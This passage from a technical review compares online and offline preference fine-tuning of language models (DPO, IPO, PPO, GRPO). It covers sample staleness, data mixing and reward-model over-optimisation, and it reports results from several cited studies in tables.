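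The idea comes from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), which trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, on preferred responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that scored 11.4 points lower on average. Tülu 3 still gained 2.1 points. Training on preferred responses from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised its GSM8K score by 5.5 points, even though the Llama model was worse at GSM8K than Tülu 3.

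SFT can't do this because it pulls the model towards the preferred responses, whatever their quality. DPO instead learns from the difference between the two sources. Suppose that a strong model writes the preferred responses with probabilities π_s and a weak model independently writes the rejected ones with probabilities π_w. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [ π_s(y|x) / π_w(y|x) ]^(1/β).

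This is the formula that Pan and colleagues derived, and it is exact here because the two responses really are independent draws.

For example, suppose checking one's work improves a solution, and the model in training already does this 60% of the time. The strong source does it 50% of the time and the weak source 20%. SFT on the strong source's solutions would lower the model's rate from 60% to 50%. The odds of checking are four times as high in the strong source as in the weak one, so DPO with β at 1 would raise the model's own odds from 1.5 to 6. The model would then check its work 86% of the time, making it better than both sources.

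Training on the contrast between two sources can also teach the model unwanted differences. If the strong source's solutions are longer as well as better, DPO will make the model's solutions longer. If the two sources differ in no useful way, adding more pairs doesn't help. The method needs no rater because it assumes that the larger model's response is better, so its success is only weak evidence of how DPO uses noisy human judgements.

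These results can be reconciled with another experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which DPO was barely better than SFT. They kept the preferred responses fixed and used the current policy's own samples as the rejected ones. On UltraFeedback, SFT on the preferred responses alone raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 12.7% to 35.8%, and DPO reached 37.6%. When the rejected responses come from the policy itself, their effect on the average update nearly cancels, as it does in SPIN, and mostly the SFT part remains. This cancellation doesn't happen when the rejected responses come from a separate weak model. The large gain from SFT also shows that the model could still improve far more through imitation in this experiment.

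The same kind of data can fail with the wrong settings, and someone who saw only the failed run might blame offline training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes DPO on the Olmo 3 pairs for a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many smaller networks. Training converged, but the model scored lower than it had after SFT. A conventional model trained with the same recipe had no such problem. The developers suspected two mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across the networks, because both were set for much higher learning rates. After they switched both off, DPO made responses more helpful without harming the model's reasoning.

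Even so, the Olmo 3 developers train their reasoning models with online reinforcement learning after DPO, to add to its gains. They use DPO because learning from the contrast between preferred and rejected responses improved the models after imitation had stopped working.

### Checkable answers and the starting model's own responses

Much of the sceptics' evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers, where the online reward differs from one learned from preferences. A reward for correct mathematics answers is usually either 1 or 0, so all the samples in a group often receive the same reward, and GRPO gets no gradient from that group. A learned reward model rarely gives two responses exactly the same score. GRPO's trouble on MATH is therefore poor evidence about online training on preferences. The experiments by Hou and colleagues support the sceptics better, because they used learned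 reward models and PPO and GRPO still slowed down.

Several of the offline successes, including Li's DPO work and the experiments by Xiao and colleagues, also used pairs of responses from the starting model. These pairs are offline because the developer collects them before training, but they match the initial policy far better than comparisons of other models' text would. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, a reward model also chose the pairs, so DPO benefited from the separate judge that online methods use.

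The same applies to a research agent, a model that answers difficult questions by searching the web. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent with SFT and then with DPO on about 21,000 pairs, drawn from the SFT model's own attempts and scored by another language model. On BrowseComp-ZH, a test of searching the Chinese web, the agent scored 26.6, slightly above WebSailor-32B, a much larger agent trained partly online, which scored 25.5. But WebExplorer-8B, an agent of the same size trained with online reinforcement learning, scored 31.8.

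Those agents had different training data, so comparing what each final stage added is more useful. DPO raised OffSeeker's score from 24.2 to 26.6. The effect of reinforcement learning varied widely. It raised another agent, WebSailor-v2, from 28.3 to 44.1, but slightly lowered DeepDive-9B, from 15.7 to 15.1. Online training was also expensive. Zhou and colleagues spent about $350 on web searches for just 50 steps of GRPO.

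One result from Pan and colleagues counts against a purely data-quality explanation. They made 10% of the UltraFeedback training data on-policy by sampling rejected responses from the model itself, without changing the average quality of the preferred responses. The AlpacaEval win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. Varying the quality of the rejected responses had a smaller effect, so their source seems to matter too. When the preferred responses were poor, adding the on-policy data raised the win rate by only about two points.

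The sceptics' argument also applies to experiments that seem to favour online training. Swamy and colleagues used the same DPO loss and settings online and offline, so tuning probably does not explain the online lead of about six points. But each online pair contained the best and worst of 25 summaries. If scores follow a bell curve, the worst of 25 is on average about two standard deviations below the mean, close to the level that Xiao and colleagues found best for the rejected response. The offline pairs were not selected this way, so better-chosen pairs could explain part of the online lead. A researcher could separate the effect of pair selection from that of online training by scoring a stored pool of 25 summaries per post from other models, picking pairs by the same rule, and comparing offline DPO on those pairs with the online run.

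## Does it matter that responses come from the current model?

In online training with a fixed reward model, the current policy writes the responses and a separate model scores them. To separate the effects of these two changes, several research groups kept the loss the same and varied only which model wrote the responses, or when it wrote them. Most found that training on responses from the current policy, or a recent copy of it, produced a better policy. How recent the copy has to be depends on how fast the policy is changing.

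### One loss, two sources of responses

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the original experiment in 2024. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model on human comparisons and treated its outputs as the true preferences. They used it to relabel four public datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's helpfulness data, Anthropic's harmlessness data, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a website where users vote on the answers of competing models. The policies had 770 million parameters.

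The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For online training, the team first fitted a 770-million-parameter preference model to the same pairs. As the policy trained, it wrote two responses to each prompt, and the preference model picked the better one. This setup slightly favoured the offline policies, because their labels came directly from the 11-billion-parameter model, while the online labels came from a smaller model trained to imitate it. The team also tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths offline, but only a single setting online.

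Both kinds of training used IPO, an alternative to the DPO loss. If Δ is the log-ratio of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, IPO minimises

(βΔ − ½)².

With β at 0.1, this loss is lowest when Δ is 5, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as Δ grows. Using the same loss for online and offline training avoids a common weakness of comparisons between PPO and DPO, which differ in much more than the source of their responses.

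A policy can also win more often just because it has moved further from its starting point, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence. On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as KL divergence grew, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. At the same KL divergence, online policies generally won more often than offline ones, and their best win rate was higher on every dataset. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for the other two datasets.

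### The same responses in a different order

The decisive test reused the online run's data. The team saved all of the roughly 128,000 labelled pairs that the online policy had produced over 4,000 steps. They confirmed that training a new policy on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, although losing even one or two batches made the learning curves diverge sharply. They then shuffled the pairs and trained a policy on them offline. The prompts, responses and labels were the same, but the policy was no longer trained on each response at about the time it would have written it.

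Overall, training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original dataset, and most of the gap to online training remained. The shuffled pairs included everything the online policy had written, along with the preference model's judgements. So neither more varied responses nor a separate judge was enough to close the gap. Since shuffling removes no information about the raters, the benefit of the original order must come from how training uses that information.

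This result counts against the hope that a sufficiently varied fixed dataset would solve the problem, but the coverage view could still be partly right. The shuffled data cover the online policy's responses, but a new policy trained on them in a different order will change in a different way and may drift towards responses that neither policy had written before. Online training would sample those responses and correct the drift, so the result is compatible with the idea that a policy needs correction as it changes.

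When Tang and colleagues slightly shuffled the order of the data, performance stayed the same. It deteriorated only when they shuffled the data more.

### Where the order mattered less

On Chat Arena, training on shuffled pairs came much closer to online training. The order also mattered less when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with SFT on the better response in each pair. With SFT, the shuffled data gave about the same trade-off between win rate and KL divergence as online training, while ordinary offline data still did worse on most of the datasets. Coverage therefore explains the gap better for SFT than for IPO.

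A likely reason is that SFT only raises the probability of responses in the dataset, so the policy can drift less. In the IPO runs, by contrast, the probability of the preferred responses in the original dataset fell under every kind of training, and fell most under offline training.

Larger policies also narrowed the gap. The team repeated the experiment with policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters and the same preference model. On two of three tasks, training on shuffled data moved closer to the online result as the policy grew. Training on the original pairs improved much more slowly relative to online training, and the results do not show whether it would ever match it.

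### Responses from a stronger policy

Shuffling puts some of the online policy's early, weaker responses near the end of training, which might have held the offline policy back. To check this, Tang and colleagues used the final online policy to generate both responses in every pair and the 11-billion-parameter model to label them. The offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on its starting point and remained far worse than the policy that generated them.

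They then varied which models generated the two responses in each pair. Pairing responses from an early online checkpoint with responses from the final one created a clearer contrast but did not help. Taking at least one response in each pair from the starting policy did help. The original dataset was already hard to beat for the same reason, since the SFT stage had trained the starting policy to produce both responses in each of its pairs. If a policy almost never generates either response, comparing them may teach it little that affects the responses it does generate.

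This finding doesn't always hold. The Olmo 3 developers improved their model with pairs written by two other models, and Pan and colleagues found that raising the quality of the preferred responses consistently helped DPO. Both used models much larger than the 770-million-parameter policies, so the outside responses may have been closer to what those larger models would generate themselves.

### Better classifiers were not better writers

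Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline policies write worse responses because they are worse at telling good ones from bad. The separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the implicit rewards of the offline policies peaked at about 70%. Part of this difference may arise because the preference model reads both responses together, whereas an implicit reward scores each one alone.

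But a policy's classification accuracy did not predict the quality of its responses. The online policies classified slightly under 50% of the original pairs correctly, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among the offline policies, accuracy had little correlation with win rate. None of the policies could rank its own samples significantly better than chance.

This makes sense if online training keeps changing which responses are compared. Once a policy has learned to prefer one of two responses, it writes fewer responses like the other one, so the next batch contains a different comparison. The policy never trains on any fixed set of pairs for long, but its responses improve. Improving an offline policy's implicit reward on its training pairs is therefore unlikely to close the gap with online training by itself. The accuracy of a separate reward model may still matter,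 because online training uses it to decide which new responses to reinforce.

### How often to refresh the responses

A team at Meta tested cases between offline and online training in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO and varied how often the model generating the responses received the latest weights. It received them after every training step in online DPO, every 5, 10 or 100 steps in semi-online DPO, and never in offline DPO. With updates every 100 steps, the average response comes from a copy about 50 steps old.

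For mathematics, the team checked final answers automatically and paired a correct response with an incorrect one. For open-ended requests, they scored the responses with an existing reward model and paired the best with the worst. The mathematics and chat scores below come from separate training runs. GPT-4 judged AlpacaEval 2.0, with a correction for length, and GPT-4o judged Arena-Hard.

| Training | Steps between refreshes | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
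|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4 | 33.9 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7 | 36.4 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | 39.3 | unstable | unstable |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 39.4 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | not reported | not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 39.6 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 38.8 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO had unusually good data here. The starting model wrote all of the training responses, and the same check or reward model chose the preference pairs for both methods. Offline DPO still finished 5 points behind online DPO on Math500 and 30 points behind on AlpacaEval, and neither unfamiliar text nor a weaker judge can explain those gaps.

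Semi-online training recovered nearly all of the difference. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 steps worked as well as refreshing after each one. In chat, the model refreshed every 10 steps nearly matched online DPO on AlpacaEval but scored 7 points lower on Arena-Hard, where the margins of error are about 2 points. Refreshing every 100 steps was too unstable to use. The chat runs had only 1,000 prompts, so the model went through all of them about three times in the 100 steps before a refresh.

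An important weakness of the comparison is that, in some configurations, the Meta team also replaced the reference policy whenever they updated the model that generated responses. Without this replacement, online DPO's responses to mathematics problems became very short and its accuracy fell. But in *Margin Dynamics*, replacing the reference policy improved DPO even without new labels, so some of the gain that the Meta team attributed to newer responses may have come from the newer reference policy.

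Some of the gains in chat may also come from exploiting the reward model, which favoured long responses. Online and semi-online training made responses longer over time, so the team chose checkpoints using a length-corrected score. Improvement in one task also did not reliably carry over to the other. Online DPO on chat alone reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0, so sampling from the current model did not protect abilities that the reward did not measure.

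### When newer responses help most

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found that the benefit of training on the current model's responses depends on how far the policy has to move. They built tasks in which response length determined the reward. In one, the shortest response was best, but the reference policy rarely wrote very short ones. In another, the best length was the dataset's average, which the reference policy already produced often.

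They trained a reward model on preference pairs for each task and then ran PPO. The policy generated between 64 and 256 responses at a time and trained on them in batches of 64, so with 256 responses, the last batch came from a policy three updates old. When short responses were best, collecting fewer at a time led to faster learning and shorter responses. When average responses were best, the number collected made almost no difference. The pattern for short responses also appeared in a more realistic experiment, in which a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters reached higher rewards when trained on newer samples.

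Old samples and repeated samples had different effects. PPO could train on the same responses eight times with little harm, because it limits the credit for moving away from the policy that generated them. Online SFT on the best of several responses has no such limit. It did better with two passes over each batch than with one, but many more passes hurt because they kept pulling the policy back towards an older version of itself.

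Tajwar and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the preferred responses to see how much a policy could gain offline by lowering the probability of bad responses. DPO did far better when the best responses were short, and about equally well when they were of average length. An offline method can therefore change a policy a lot if its data include the kind of response the policy needs to learn. If the reference policy already produces good responses often, even SFT may be enough.

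On the tasks that rewarded short responses, online DPO learned faster and ended with a better policy than either offline DPO or PPO. It benefited both from training on responses sampled from the current policy and from the DPO loss, which made strong use of the contrast between those responses.

The study's theoretical section attributes the difference in speed to the direction of the KL divergence. Offline SFT on good responses minimises KL(target ‖ π), which is large when the policy gives too little probability to any response in the target distribution. The policy therefore spreads its probability over all the good responses. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(π ‖ target), which is large when the policy produces responses that are very unlikely under the target, so the policy can quickly stop producing bad responses and concentrate on a few good ones. For a given target, both divergences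 are zero at the same policy, so their direction explains why reinforcement learning gets there sooner, but not why offline training would permanently stop short of it.

In one of the toy experiments, offline IPO made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely when there were few prompts. As the number of prompts grew relative to the model's capacity, the preferred responses also began to lose probability, and other responses gained it. This fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that extra pairs can cause displacement, though extra pairs don't always cause it. When Tajwar and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback, the preferred responses became more likely, perhaps because the two responses in each pair often came from models of very different ability.

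### Mixing the model's responses with other models' responses

Some studies call responses "on-policy" if the starting model wrote them, even if they are never regenerated as the model trains. These studies compare responses from different sources, while the Meta experiment compares responses the same model wrote at different points in training.

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, kept the DPO loss and the number of pairs the same and changed only which models generated the responses. The responses that didn't come from the current model came from the many models used to build UltraFeedback. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

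| Source of the pairs | Tülu 3 8B SFT | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.5% | 24.4% |
| Other models | 14.2% | 27.9% |
| The starting model | 15.2% | 27.3% |
| Half from each | 20.6% | 29.4% |

Neither the model's own responses nor other models' responses had a clear advantage alone, but a mixture beat both. The mixture also beat HyPO by 1.5 to 2.5 points. HyPO uses new samples only to control the KL divergence. The Llama model's own responses worked better on mathematics and coding questions, by 5.7 and 7.0 points, while other models' responses worked better on creative writing and recommendations, by about 3 points each. These categories are small parts of one benchmark, so these differences are less certain than the overall result.

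Variety alone does not explain the mixture's success. When Li and Khashabi got more varied responses from the Llama model by raising its output randomness, its win rate fell slightly. When they asked the model directly for different responses, it fell to 21.4%. Outside models added good responses that the starting model was unlikely to write. Keeping only the highest-scoring 40% of the outside data improved the mixture further.

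*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion with Tülu 3 8B. Pairing one of the model's own responses with one from another model produced an average score 1.4 points higher than using only outside responses, and 2.6 points higher than using only the model's own. All three datasets had the same number of pairs per prompt and the same distribution of score differences.

The mixture failed when the source of a response revealed its label. When every preferred response came from another model and every rejected one from Tülu, the average over three benchmarks fell from 29.4 to 15.9, slightly below the untrained model's 16.9. Reversing the sources gave an average of 23.4. He and colleagues suggest that the model learned superficial differences between the sources instead of differences in quality.

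The formula for learning from contrast shows how severe this can be. Suppose other models open with a particular phrase 20% of the time and the starting model 10% of the time. The odds of the phrase are then 2.25 times as high in the preferred responses. With β at 0.1, DPO's optimum multiplies the starting model's odds by 2.25¹⁰, or about 3,300, so the policy would open with the phrase more than 99% of the time, even if raters did not care about it.

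Sampling new responses from the current policy could stop this runaway effect. Once the policy has adopted the phrase, the rejected responses it writes will contain the phrase too, and training on the pairs will no longer reinforce it. This may be why Pan and colleagues saw no such collapse when the current policy wrote the rejected responses and outside models wrote the preferred ones.

### How stale is too stale

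By 2026, outdated samples had become a practical problem for reinforcement learning on long reasoning tasks. Some responses take much longer to generate than others, and in asynchronous systems the slow ones can be several updates old by the time the policy is trained on them.

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* that counting updates is not enough, because a policy moves further per update when the learning rate is high. They trained two Llama 3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and varied both the number of updates between refreshes and the learning rate. The table gives the update at which training collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

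| Updates between refreshes | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | stable | stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Every run was stable when the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates between refreshes was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less, and every run collapsed when this product was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. If the number of updates between refreshes doubled, staying stable therefore required roughly halving the learning rate. With 32 updates between refreshes, the 3-billion-parameter model collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, but remained stable for about 1,400 updates at 8 × 10⁻⁸.

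Among the runs that collapsed, the timing depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate doubled the number of updates before the collapse. A lower learning rate can therefore delay a collapse without preventing it, and the unstable runs often improved before they collapsed, so someone running a short experiment could easily conclude that old samples are harmless.

The exact thresholds will not transfer to other models. In a similar test with Qwen3 8B, collapse took twice as many updates at the same learning rate. These runs also used plain GRPO, without any of the corrections designed for old samples. *GAC* (2026) tested one such correction, which stabilises training by controlling gradient alignment. With this correction and samples 16 updates old, Qwen3 8B averaged 53.7% on seven reasoning benchmarks, compared with 53.8% when trained on current samples. Other corrections scored 4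 to 5 points lower. With samples 32 updates old, plain GRPO collapsed while the corrected version stayed stable.

Old samples can also look worse than they are. In *DORA* (2026), which describes an asynchronous training system, 58.9% of responses from the current version of the model were correct, compared with 55.6% of those from the previous version. The older responses were typically 47% longer, because harder problems take longer to answer and the model is more likely to change in the meantime. The accuracy gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty, though this doesn't show that the older responses were equally useful for training.

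Discarding old samples can introduce its own bias. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time spent writing a response from the time the finished response waits in a queue. A rule that rejects responses by total age would discard more responses to hard problems, which tend to take longer to write, and leave the model to train on short responses to easy ones.

Samples do not need to come from the exact current policy, but how many updates old they can safely be varies between runs. A developer can use older samples if the policy is changing slowly or the algorithm corrects for the change. Most of the evidence on precise limits comes from math problems with automatically checked answers. The Meta team's trouble with chat suggests that training with learned rewards may need fresh samples more often, although their chat runs also had different settings and far fewer prompts.

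### Which explanations survive

The evidence supports a modified form of the coverage view. In most of the tests by Tang and colleagues, a larger or more varied dataset did not replace online sampling, but responses similar to those the current policy would generate did help. HyPO's gains from unlabelled samples are consistent with this.

Swamy and colleagues' "online" run was offline by the Meta team's definition, because the starting policy wrote all the summaries before training. Its gain came from replacing other models' text with the policy's own and having a reward model choose the pairs. The Meta team started with similar data and improved further by generating new responses during training. The claim that judging is easier to learn than writing can explain the first gain, but not why newer responses help when the judge stays the same.

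Sceptics can still point to the refreshed reference policy and to the cases where the order of the data hardly mattered. Poor pair selection is a less convincing explanation for the Meta results, because the offline and online runs chose pairs by the same rule.

These experiments show that a policy can learn more from the same judge when its responses are recent, which is one reason offline training might level off sooner. None of them measured how the gap changes as human labels are added, so they do not establish that online training will keep improving. Asghari and colleagues' offline RLHF fell far behind even though it sampled from the current policy.

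## How far reward-model quality carries online training, and when it stops

Online training also depends on the reward model that scores the policy's responses. If the reward model is fixed, its scores are the policy's only information about the raters' preferences. The policy can keep sampling new responses, but each update favours whatever the reward model scores highly, including responses it overrates. Online training should therefore level off too, at a point that depends on the quality of the reward model.

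### True quality rises, then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured where that point lies. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They labelled 100,000 pairs with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then used PPO to train a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold model's score as the measure of true quality. The gold score rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

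If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score follows

R(d) = d · (a − b log d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. The peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the score equals b · d. With a at 1 and b at 0.5, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.36 standard deviations above the starting policy's, at a KL divergence of 7.4 nats. By 55 nats the whole gain has gone. If b is 0.4 instead, the peak moves out to 20 nats and rises to 1.79. In the experiments, a hardly changed with the size of the reward model, but b fell smoothly as the reward models grew, so larger ones gave a later and higher peak.

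The two constants reflect different kinds of error. Random noise in the scores wastes some of the optimisation. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, only half of the apparent gain is real. But under simple assumptions, noise alone never makes true quality fall. It falls only when errors grow as the policy leaves the reward model's training data. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Gao and colleagues attribute most of b to this second kind of error.

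More labels also helped the reward models, which barely did better than guessing with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Above that, every model improved with more data, though the team found no clean formula for the effect. Using four times as many comparisons gave a substantially better result, but training four times on the same ones made no difference.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, runs with a KL penalty had no higher gold score than runs without one. The penalty acted like early stopping, which keeps a policy from training past its peak gold score but doesn't raise that peak. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

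### How much improvement a set of comparisons can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply a formula for the effect of data. In their model, the rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses are suitable for any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain over the starting policy is at most

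σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

The first limit, K, applies even when every true reward is known, because writing rare, excellent responses more often increases KL divergence. The second limit comes from the labels. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The labels contain no information about other responses, so the policy can at best pick the highest-reward one of those 2pM. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

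With p at 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Comparisons | Largest gain the labels allow, in standard deviations | KL divergence beyond which labels are the limit, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.26 | 5.3 |
| 100,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 1 million | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 10 million | 4.94 | 12.2 |

Doubling the gain in the first row would take about 80 billion comparisons. This curve would look like a plateau on an ordinary chart. The formula also implies that each tenfold increase in labels justifies adding about 2.3 nats to the KL budget.

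The bound holds however the policy uses the labels, so within this model it applies equally to DPO and reinforcement learning and can't explain why one levels off before the other. It also assumes that the developer chooses the pairs without knowing anything about their rewards, which excludes labels collected on an improving policy. And because the rewards are independent, learning that one response is good gives no information about similar ones, whereas real reward models generalise.

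Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They used each reward model to pick the best of up to 8,192 responses and recorded the highest gold score it reached. For the smallest reward model, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation, one in log M explained 99.0%, and one in √M only 80.3%. Growth was clearly close to logarithmic, but the first two curves fit too similarly to tell which is right. The shape changed little when random noise reversed a third of the labels. All the responses came from the starting model, and the team trained no policies. Picking the best of 8,192 samples moves at most about 8 nats from the starting model, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a policy moves further.

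### Over-optimisation without a reward model

DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained three sizes of Pythia model on TL;DR with three offline losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven strengths of KL penalty. Under all three losses, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The formula that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, although a parabola in d fitted them about as well.

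In the runs with weak penalties, the largest model usually performed best a quarter of the way through its first pass over the data. It then got worse, even though every pair was still new to it. A developer who looked only at the final checkpoint would conclude that more pairs were harmful, but a stronger penalty or an earlier stop might have kept the gain. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost at once, while the largest hardly over-optimised under IPO.

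Both methods can therefore pass a peak. The practical question is which one reaches a higher peak from the same labels.

### The same labels, with and without a reward model

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on five preference datasets of at most about 61,000 examples each. Both methods used the same labels and starting model, a 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 based on Llama 2. Scores are averaged over six categories, from factual knowledge to safety, and the starting model scored 56.8.

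| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Its lead reached 2.5% in mathematics and 1.2% in general domains, while its truthfulness scores were 2.5 points lower on average. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of method. Good preference data improved instruction following and truthfulness by up to 8%, and DPO did about as well with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer as with 158,530 from HH-RLHF. This supports the sceptics' view that offline training often levels off because of the preference pairs and not the method, though PPO's lead on identical data shows that the method also matters.

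The team then kept PPO and its prompts the same and changed the reward model. They trained reward models of two sizes, on either UltraFeedback alone or a larger mixture of datasets. RewardBench tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The "best of 16" column shows how much results improve on tests that require long answers when the reward model chooses among 16 responses from the starting model.

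| Reward model | RewardBench | Best of 16 | GSM8K after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

The larger UltraFeedback reward model nearly doubled the gain from best-of-16 selection. After PPO, it added 5 points in school mathematics but only 0.6 to the overall average. Training the smaller reward model on the mixture raised its RewardBench score by almost 19 points, but the resulting policy was slightly worse. Hou and colleagues also found only modest benefits from a larger reward model. A reward model can evidently become much better at choosing among the starting model's responses without making PPO much more effective.

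In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), Wang, Bukharin and colleagues found larger differences between methods using a stronger model (Llama 3.1 70B Instruct) and 6,766 human-labelled pairs. They tried three versions of DPO, and the table shows the one they judged best, which gives more weight to pairs where the raters had a strong preference.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
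|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| DPO, weighted by strength of preference | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 |

No version of DPO beat either online method, though one tied with PPO on MT-Bench. REINFORCE beat PPO by 26 points on Arena-Hard, a far larger gap than the one between PPO and DPO. Both online methods used the same reward model and prompts, so reward-model quality can't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues suspect that errors in PPO's value network caused it. The REINFORCE model also produced the longest responses, but it still led on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

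The comparison with DPO isn't perfectly matched, because the reward model was trained on separate helpfulness ratings before the preference pairs, and DPO never used those ratings. Some of the online advantage may therefore come from the extra labels.

### Why an accurate reward model can give a weak signal

RewardBench and similar tests measure only accuracy, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures this with reward variance, the average squared distance between the scores and their mean, over responses that the current policy generates.

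Suppose a policy writes responses A, B and C each a third of the time and almost never writes D, which is gibberish. Scores must lie between −1 and 1.

| | True reward | Accurate but flat model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.52 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 100% | 83% |
| Reward variance | | 0.0003 | 0.13 |

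The flat model uses nearly all its score range to separate gibberish from ordinary answers. If each response has its own logit, a small reinforcement-learning step changes that logit in proportion to the response's probability times the gap between its score and the mean score. For A, the gap is 0.02 under the flat model and 0.5 under the less accurate model, so A's logit changes 25 times as much under the less accurate model. True reward initially rises more than 17 times as fast under that model, despite its mistake about B and C.

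A KL penalty makes the flat model's disadvantage permanent. With β at 0.1, the optimal policy writes A 40% of the time under the flat model and 99.9% under the less accurate one. Lowering β would fix this in the example, but in practice it would also give the policy more freedom to exploit the reward model's errors. Variance also helps only when the scores are roughly accurate. If the less accurate model had overrated B instead of C, its optimal policy could have been the worse one.

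Razin and colleagues proved that raising either the learned or the true reward by a fixed amount takes time at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, leaving out other factors. Cutting the variance to an eighth therefore doubles this minimum time.

They tested the idea by training a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model against six reward models, with a separate, stronger one supplying the true reward. One of the six ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy much more slowly than reward models that ranked 59% to 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly. At first, training on one of these imperfect models worked better than training on the true reward. With longer training, though, true quality levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and could fall. In this experiment, variance mattered most for how fast the policy improved, and accuracy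 mattered most for how long it kept improving.

Across the six models, the gain in true reward after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These exact values may not generalize, because the sample is small and the team built one model to be accurate but have low variance.

The experiment also shows why a reward model can score well on a benchmark and still guide a particular policy poorly. When all its training pairs came from UltraFeedback, the reward model ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own responses. When all the training pairs came from the policy, it ranked 63% of UltraFeedback pairs and 66% of the policy's pairs correctly, and the reward variance was twice as high, which gave the policy a stronger signal. In other experiments, the best reward model depended on the starting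 policy, so a reward model that suits the policy at the start of training may suit it less well later.

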